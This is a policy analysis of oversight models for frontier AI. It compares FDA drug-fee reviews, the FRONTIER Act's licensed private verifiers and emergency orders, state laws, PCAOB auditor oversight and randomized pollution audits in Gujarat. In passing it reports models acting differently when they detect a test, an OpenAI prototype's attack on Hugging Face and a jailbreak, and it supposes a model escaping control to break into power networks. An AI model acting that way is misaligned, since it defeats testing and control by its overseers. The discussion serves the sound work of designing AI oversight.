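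The fee formula accounts for growth in the number of applications, an advantage over a fixed appropriation, which does not rise with the workload. But the extra money does not guarantee extra staff. By the end of fiscal 2025, the FDA's main drug centre had filled only one of the four reviewer posts it had created under this part of the formula.

### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's authority to collect the fees lasts five years at a time and next expires on 30 September 2027. In August 2026, after more than a year of talks with the industry, the agency published a proposed agreement for the following five years. It must send Congress a final version by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

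The proposal would cut the programme's base revenue by about $48.3 million, mostly through administrative savings. It would also halve the fee for applications that include data from a new early-stage trial in the United States. This discount has little to do with the cost of the review, and shows how a fee schedule can come to serve other political aims.

The FDA would also be able to extend a review deadline once, at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Khan's proposal for CAISI includes a similar extension. After more than 30 years of working to deadlines, the FDA and the industry apparently still think they need some flexibility.

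If Congress missed the September date, the FDA could no longer collect the fees. Its reserves at the end of fiscal 2025 would have covered about eleven and a half weeks of fee-funded work. A lapse seems unlikely, and RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a senior official does not expect the November election results to affect the renewal. An AI testing office that depended on expiring fees would face the same risk, probably with fewer allies in Congress than the drug programme has.

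### Faster reviews and later safety problems

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The Chamber of Commerce puts the median today at 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority drugs. It credits the fee law with the whole improvement, but a simple comparison over time can't show that the law caused all of it. The gains from the law were probably still large. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that it was worth $11 billion to $13 billion to producers and $5 billion to $19 billion to consumers.

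Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines also made drugs less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues compared drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved close to the deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 per cent later got a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, against 5 per cent of 226 others. Carpenter said the FDA's records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

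The larger 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues first examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. The study then followed 337 drugs after approval, adjusting for disease, novelty, year of submission and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs.

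The withdrawal figure probably depends on very few drugs. At the long-run rate of less than 2 per cent, a sample of 337 would include no more than about seven withdrawals. Difficult drugs may also take reviewers until the deadline to assess and later cause safety problems for reasons unrelated to haste. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reanalysed the link between deadlines and safety problems with corrected data and additional controls, and found it neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had an institutional interest in that answer, but the objections still have to be judged on their merits.

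Cohen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by studying deadlines not set by law. They found that American regulators approve about 15 per cent of their drugs in December, roughly twice the share of an average month, and that approvals also cluster at the ends of months. Regulators in Europe and Asia show a similar pattern. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported harms, and December's drugs did not appear to be more complex than others. They roughly estimate that the rushes lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 additional deaths a year, but they could not measure how many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner.

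The evidence that officials bunch their approvals before deadlines is much stronger than the evidence that this harms patients. If haste does cause harm, abolishing the legal deadlines would not end it, since reviewers also rush to finish work before holidays. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some of the drugs from busy periods a second review before they go on sale. An AI testing agency could likewise give some models a second review before release when several arrive in the same month.

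### Whether fees make the FDA beholden to drug companies

Critics of the fees say that an agency cannot judge an industry impartially while being funded by it. In the BMJ article *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?*, Wolfe (2014) pointed to a study that found more black-box warnings and safety withdrawals after the fee law than before it. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the funding source from the effect of review speed, which changed at the same time.

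Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, tried to separate the effects of review speed and industry fees, using drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 and adjusting for how widely each was used. Serious adverse reactions were more common with drugs that had faster reviews. Once Olson accounted for speed, the fees themselves had little association with harm. The review deadlines that the industry obtained in return for its fees may therefore affect safety more than the fees do.

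The design of the fees also limits the influence any one company can gain by paying them. A company pays when it applies, whatever the outcome, and cannot take its application to a more lenient agency. The FDA gains little financially from approving a drug, because the fee formula sets a total for the year and divides it among the companies expected to pay. An additional product on the market therefore mostly lowers everybody's program fee.

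The industry has more influence over the terms of the whole programme. Every five years the FDA has to negotiate with the companies that supply most of its review budget, and they mainly want speed and predictability. The National Academies found that the FDA had used its additional drug-review staff mostly to shorten reviews and improve related work, such as meetings with companies, rather than to build the full range of skills a safety agency needs. Patients' and consumers' groups take part in separate consultations. According to FDA minutes, during the latest round they were still asking whether the agency would publish the legal changes it was recommending.

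### How far an AI model resembles a medicine

Ten years after approval, a drug still contains the active ingredient tested in its trials, whereas Calder, the invented developer from earlier, might change Heron every few weeks, connect it to new tools or loosen one of its filters. An approval would have to name the version, its safeguards and the tools it could use, and somebody would have to decide which changes needed a new review. The FDA also approves a drug for particular conditions, but customers use a general-purpose model for whatever they like. Five to ten years of trials would be far too long for a product that competitors may overtake within months.

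A drug trial has a defined endpoint, such as survival after five years, and researchers can count how many patients in each group reach it. Testers can count how many practice networks Heron breaks into, but they cannot run a trial to count catastrophes. AISI's work also suggests that some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which a drug cannot do.

Drug companies can produce most of the evidence themselves because they and the FDA largely agree on what a good trial looks like. AI developers and regulators have no such agreement on how to test for loss of control, so a law requiring developers to prove their models safe would not settle what counts as proof.

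The comparison works better for the early stages of drug development. A compound can hurt the first volunteer who takes it, so the FDA can first object years before the drug could go on sale. A model can also do damage before release, as OpenAI's prototype did at Hugging Face. A government could require a developer to submit a containment plan before letting a powerful new model work as an agent, much as a drug company submits a trial plan.

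A company may start a small, supervised drug trial if the FDA does not object within 30 days, but it cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. OpenAI's blueprint would give automatic permission at the more dangerous point, when a model becomes available to everyone. The drug rules suggest keeping automatic permission for limited tests and requiring an explicit decision before general release.

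Some people would allow drugs on sale sooner and gather more of the evidence afterwards. RAPS's *Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness* quotes Zettler and colleagues, who object that this ignores "the shortcomings of postmarket evidence generation." Later evidence about an open-weight model would be even less useful to a regulator, because nobody can recall downloaded copies the way pharmacies can send back a dangerous drug.

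## Licensed private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would leave most of the examining of frontier AI models to private firms. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and each of the largest developers would have to retain one to judge whether the developer's precautions against catastrophe are good enough. A developer would not need an IVO's approval to release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could halt the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

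### Three tiers of developer

A developer enters the lowest tier once it starts training a model using more than 10^26 operations. To reach a higher tier, it must meet both a revenue test and a spending test. Both tests include the developer's affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
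| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain an IVO for continuing assessment |

Because both tests apply, a company with rich investors and few customers can stay in the lowest tier. A company that had spent $9 billion on AI and sold $40 million of services would need no safety framework or audit. The duty to publish reports begins when a model is released, so if the company released none, it would only have to report incidents.

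A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would keep the workload manageable as more models pass 10^26 operations. But better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing, and only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model below the thresholds.

### The yearly compliance audit

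A large developer's framework has to cover how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the weights from theft. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for these frameworks. Strict enough requirements would prevent developers from making their audits easy by promising almost nothing.

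Every year the developer hires an outside auditor to check whether the developer is following its own framework. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence" but no licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted records and talk to staff, although the developer may ban copying or require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Breaking its own framework could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

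Calder, the hypothetical developer, could still pass this audit with its leaking filter. An IVO would judge whether the filter was good enough, but Calder would need one only if it were in the top tier.

### Getting and keeping a licence

To become an IVO, an organisation submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan describes its tests, its staff and subcontractors, how it will keep its methods up to date, and how it will decide what a failing developer must fix. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of safety.

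The bill mostly leaves it to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure to define independence. Those regulations would have to address developers choosing and presumably paying their own IVOs, as companies do with their financial auditors. The bill's ban on fees that depend on the findings covers compliance auditors but not IVOs.

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, if the IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence, or if progress in AI makes its methods obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing. It may also tempt them to pad their reports with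 minor recommendations in case one later proves important.

Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If the office took the full 180 days to write its rules and another six months to license an IVO, developers could wait until two years after enactment to hire one, and the first assessment report could come six months after that. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, so an administration that disliked the programme could delay it indefinitely by rejecting every applicant as inadequate.

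### Immunity from lawsuits

Victims of a catastrophe could sue the licensed IVO that had assessed the model only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A business could not sue the IVO over lost equipment, even if the equipment was worth a billion dollars. An IVO that acted consistently with its legal duties and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

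Firms might refuse the work without some protection from lawsuits, because a single claim could exceed any insurance they could buy. But the bill protects them more than this problem requires. An IVO would owe no damages for ordinary carelessness, so the main penalty would be losing its licence. A cap on damages would also have made the work insurable, while still making careless IVOs pay some damages.

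The immunity covers only losses connected with a catastrophic risk, so it seems to leave out smaller accidents. If an IVO ran a test like AISI's in July and the model damaged a stranger's software, that person could probably still sue.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

IVOs would judge developers against the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It counts only if the model would contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

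Suppose an assessor expects Heron to bring $20 billion in benefits and sees a 1 per cent chance that it will help somebody kill 10,000 people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Heron passes easily, though many people would find that chance of 10,000 deaths unacceptable. Another assessor who puts the chance at 30 per cent gets an expected loss of $30 billion, so Heron fails. Neither assessor has a reliable way to measure the probability, and the bill does not prescribe a method of calculation.

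The standard makes some sense, because no developer can reduce the risk to zero and a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. The FDA also weighs a drug's benefits against its harms. But a patient who accepts a drug's risks usually hopes to benefit personally, while the victims of an engineered disease may never have used the model that helped to make it. The standard also allows a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one. Once the benefits exceed the risk, a developer can meet the standard without taking further precautions, even cheap ones. Regulations could at least require developers to take any precaution that costs little compared with the risk it removes.

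### Access and the six-month interval

An IVO can ask for unredacted records, interviews with staff, access to the developer's systems and anything else it reasonably needs. The developer may impose security rules, but only ones narrowly designed to protect confidential information. The IVO's report must describe any important limits on its work. Its assessment covers internal use as well as release, so OpenAI's prototype could have come under review before the attack on Hugging Face, if it was above the compute threshold and the programme had been running.

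The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months. On 20 November 2026, METR reported that the length of task AI models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, task length would roughly triple in six months. If the best model could complete 20-hour tasks at one report, the best model at the next could complete tasks of more than 60 hours. Task length would rise about tenfold between yearly compliance audits.

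METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are a poor guide to biological risk. The trend is more relevant to cyberattacks, because an attack may fail if the agent cannot keep working for long enough. An IVO could correctly report in March that Heron was unable to complete such an attack, and by summer Calder could have trained a successor that can.

The bill does not require an assessment before each release, so Calder could release a new model the day after one report and almost six months before the next. The IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that new information, new abilities or changes to a model have invalidated its earlier findings. An IVO that pays little attention between reports might never reach that conclusion. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or a substantial change to a model.

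### An adverse report, day by day

Suppose Calder is now a very large developer. On 1 March its IVO sends a report to Calder and the Under Secretary at the same time. In it, the IVO finds that Heron's filter is too weak and that Calder lacks adequate controls on its own engineers' use of the unfiltered model.

Calder has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do, so it must reply by 15 March. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate, which makes the opinion due on 22 March if Calder uses all 14 days. By 31 March, 30 days after the original report, Calder must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings along with the opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

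If the IVO finds Calder's response inadequate, Calder does not have to publish that opinion, and the bill does not clearly require it to repair the filter. The bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day for missing a deadline, withholding records or misrepresenting something important, but it does not expressly allow them for rejecting the IVO's advice. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) similarly objected that the June draft might let a developer hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the recommendations.

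The July bill requires regulations on the "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." The Under Secretary might use this wording to make developers carry out an IVO's recommendations, but it could refer only to corrective action by the IVO. Commenting on the June draft, Bullock warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into such language. An explicit requirement that developers fix serious deficiencies by a set date would be safer.

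### Emergency orders

The consequences would be much more serious if the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose that on 1 March it discovers that copies of Heron inside Calder have escaped their controls and are breaking into the networks of power companies. The IVO has 72 hours, until 4 March, to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who may then act but does not have to.

The Secretary serves a provisional order on 6 March that bans internal use of Heron. Calder would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing that the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days, until 20 April, and the Secretary cannot renew it on the same facts.

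Calder has ten days to request a hearing, and does so on 16 March. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, must hold the hearing and decide by 15 April. The government must disclose the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.

The Secretary can issue a final order if they still find an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued on 15 April would last 90 days, until 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. The order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed. Violations could cost Calder up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

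Calder can now challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge may overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Before the final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims. A Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without ever defending the evidence before a judge. That may be reasonable when a real emergency requires speed, but it also leaves room for political abuse.

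These procedures would still have improved on the June directive against Anthropic's models, which came with no specific written explanation. The bill would require written reasons. It would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The jailbreak Anthropic described seems far below that standard. But an official could give a different national security reason and argue that the bill's limit on other powers did not apply.

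The emergency power covers developers in all three tiers, although only top-tier developers have IVOs that must refer imminent dangers. Smaller developers must report critical incidents, including loss of control, but the bill requires nobody to pass those reports on to the Secretary. An order also covers modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The order does little about open weights, because outsiders who have already downloaded them are bound only if they knowingly act together with the developer.

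### How the bill changed after June

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much broader draft in early June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also covered schools, jobs, cybersecurity and research. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers doubted it would get out of committee.

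The June draft would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to have an IVO do both its compliance audit and its adequacy assessment. In July the sponsors gave the compliance audit to unlicensed auditors and kept IVOs for the very largest companies. This should make better use of scarce experts, but a developer with, say, $4 billion in revenue over three years and a very capable model would no longer undergo an independent adequacy assessment.

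The sponsors also shortened several deadlines. Developers would have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and IVOs would have 72 hours instead of seven days to refer imminent dangers. Under the June version, those referrals went to federal and state attorneys general, who could seek fines and court orders, but there were no emergency orders.

Under the June draft, an IVO could have lost its licence over an unsafe model even if it had warned the developer, but the July bill protects an honest IVO in that position. The sponsors also dropped CAISI as the licensing body, along with the $100 million a year they had planned to authorise for it, and left out whistleblower protections. The July bill has no expiry date, whereas the June rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

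In a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the draft. The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to its energy and science committees the day it was introduced. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action. Like the Senate bills, H.R. 9925 will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

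### State audits and the limits on state law

Illinois, California and New York already have laws on frontier developers, but only Illinois requires an outside audit. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as otherwise very similar. All three require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. According to Bullock, a company can comply by publishing a document that covers the required subjects in little detail, as xAI did with its framework. An outside auditor could check whether xAI kept its promises, but would have little to check if the promises were vague.

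New York's legislators considered requiring outside audits but left them out of the final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lets a new office in the state's financial services department write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

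The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July, requires developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Developers pay their auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The state has no explicit power to write detailed auditing rules that might prevent this.

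Bullock preferred the federal draft partly because the government would license the auditors. Since the July changes, the FRONTIER Act would require licences only for IVOs, not for compliance auditors, whose qualifications it describes in much the same general terms as the Illinois law does. The race to the bottom that Bullock predicts for Illinois could therefore happen nationally.

The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits and assessments, or report incidents. A state could not run its own catastrophic-risk tests as a condition of release, because the ban covers assessment by anyone other than the developer. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set terms for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could receive reports under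 the federal law and sue developers that broke it.

The Act bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers existing laws. A state might argue that its current obligations are not new. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office identifies the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

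The limits on states would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its framework rules. Congress could avoid this gap by suspending each state duty only when the matching federal one begins.

Bullock judged the June draft harmful overall because it would have displaced almost any state law aimed at AI development, including rules on child safety, but said that replacing state laws on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise". The July bill comes close to that compromise. But Bullock also worried about fixing rules from 2026 in place while AI continues to improve, and the July bill's limits on states would be permanent, unlike those in the June draft.

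### The argument over private verifiers

The case for IVOs starts from the shortage of good tests. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for having licensed organisations judge a developer's framework instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods and wants the government to revoke the licences of those whose work fails scrutiny. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office calls private organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the June draft.

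Competition among verifiers will produce better tests only if somebody rewards the verifiers that have them. Developers choose their own verifiers, and a developer in a hurry may prefer the least demanding one. The government can revoke a verifier's licence for poor work, but it has to discover the poor work first. Catastrophes are rare, so a verifier with weak tests could keep a clean record for years. Near misses like the attack on Hugging Face would expose some weaknesses sooner.

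The market would also be very small, with only about five frontier developers, which is why Khan wants the government to assess them directly. If four IVOs shared five clients, most would have only one, and losing that client could put an IVO out of business. Revoking an IVO's licence could leave a developer without an assessor, so the Under Secretary might hesitate to do it. The sponsors seem to have anticipated some of these problems, because their bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

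The government would still have to do technical work under licensing, because the Under Secretary has to find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate. Officials who could tell a good plan from a bad one could probably run many of the tests themselves. If adequate tests do not exist yet, no honest applicant can meet the requirement, and the office would have to either license organisations whose methods it doubted or postpone the whole programme.

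Government testers also have problems, such as CAISI's turnover of directors and closeness to the White House. Private verifiers would put some distance between politicians and the tests, though a political appointee would still control their licences. Bullock points out that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. An administration that didn't care about AI safety could neglect either system.

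Direct government examination looks better for weapons tests that need classified knowledge, since few private firms could compete to do them. The case for private firms is stronger for reviews of a company's controls and governance, which are closer to ordinary auditing. In both areas, the government would learn more about the quality of the work if a second team sometimes repeated it. The bill lets the Under Secretary order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, so the office could compare verifiers without waiting for a disaster. The office's own staff could not easily repeat the tests, because the bill gives them access to an IVO's reports and supporting materials but not to the developer's models.

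## Who pays the auditor in company accounts and factory pollution

Under the FRONTIER Act, AI developers would choose their own auditors, as American companies already do for their accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress kept that arrangement but set up a board to inspect the auditors. Researchers went further in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. They assigned auditors to factories by lottery, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent.

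### What a financial auditor certifies

A listed company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside accounting firm examines them. The auditor tests a sample of transactions, for example by asking customers to confirm what they owe. It then gives an opinion on whether the statements fairly present the company's finances under accounting rules. At many larger companies it also gives an opinion on internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud. A clean opinion does not mean that the company is well run or a good investment.

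This is close to a compliance audit of an AI developer. But a listed company cannot write its own accounting rules, whereas Calder, the invented developer, writes the safety framework its auditor applies.

Enron hid large debts from investors while its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. Andersen also earned consulting fees from Enron, so objecting could have cost it both its audit and consulting fees. In *Making environmental audits honest*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues treat the scandal as an example of an old problem, auditors who are more loyal to the company than to the public.

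Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit. This removes one financial pressure on auditors, but another remains because the companies they audit still pay the audit fee.

Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires only that the partners leading an audit hand over to colleagues after five years, so a company may keep the same firm indefinitely. Changing firms brings in an auditor with no earlier judgements to defend, and the old firm works more carefully if it knows a competitor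 will soon see the books. But the new firm may miss things while it learns the company's accounts.

### How the oversight board works

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that the SEC supervises. An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a listed company. But of 1,444 registered firms, 60 per cent perform none of the audits that the board oversees, according to CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026).

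The board inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. Only six firms are large enough for yearly inspection. Inspectors examine the evidence behind some of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky plus a few chosen at random. The most serious finding, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been correct, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte.

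By law the PCAOB publishes a report on every inspection, but only after the firm has had 30 days to challenge the draft. Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay confidential if the firm deals with them within 12 months, according to the board's report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a good reason to fix the problems, but it keeps their clients uninformed for a year. In September 2026 the board released further parts of two old reports because the firms had not fixed their problems in time.

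The board can also fine auditors and bar them from the work. It brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, and the penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

Most of the board's money comes from a levy on listed companies and on broker-dealers, which trade securities. The levy is separate from the fee that a company pays its own auditor, so the accounting firms that the board inspects cannot reduce its income by taking their business elsewhere. The board is much less protected from politicians, because the SEC has to approve the levy and the budget each year. For 2026, the SEC approved a budget of $362 million and cut the levy by 18.4 per cent to $306 million, as CFO Dive reported. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, likens the levy to a tax on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC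 Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).

### A sudden improvement in the largest firms' audits

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at each of the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
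| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value. Their combined rate fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its own result.

George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, is sceptical of the results. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that earlier trends pointed to a combined rate of 14 to 17 per cent. The board reviewed 64 audits at each of the four firms in 2025, too many for luck to be a likely explanation. Unlike the year before, it published no study of how the firms had improved. Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly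 the SEC, removed findings the inspectors had proposed.

These figures cannot show whether inspectors became more lenient. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved sharply, which makes special treatment for the Big Four a less convincing explanation, but general leniency would have lowered every firm's rate. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors still faulted 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they chose in 2025. The rates could also have changed because inspectors picked different kinds of audits. The law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections confidential, so investors cannot compare the drafts with what the board published. An overseer of AI auditors would be easier to trust if it published how it chose its cases and how often it dropped a finding after an objection.

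### The attempt to abolish the board

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and ordered cuts. The board expected to have 817 staff by the end of 2026, 47 fewer than a year earlier, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. Experienced auditors are obvious candidates to oversee auditing, but appointing them invites suspicion of favouritism when their former firm gets its best result ever.

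The board has since begun to loosen its own rules. A 2024 standard required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, and the board has proposed dropping it, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. It also planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The SEC also plans to ease audit rules from the Enron period. This could cost accounting firms more than $400 million in fees, and the firms are trying to prevent it (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*). When a law requires companies to buy audits, auditors have a financial interest in keeping that law, whether or not the audits are useful.

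In November the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, and a plan for the years to 2030. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the plan would focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This may be a sensible use of a shrinking staff in accounting, but an AI overseer with the same policy would ignore careless auditors until a catastrophe happened.

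### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the state's most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

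Everyone involved told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009. The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

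Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, whom the plant had to accept. Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, whatever they reported. This was enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that their readings might be checked, but not at which plants.

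In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided the result by the normal spread of readings to put different pollutants on one scale. They combined the scores for water and air. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

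### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old rules without telling the auditors in advance. The results for airborne particles were especially bad. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent were above it when rechecked. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with only 19 per cent of the recheck readings. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

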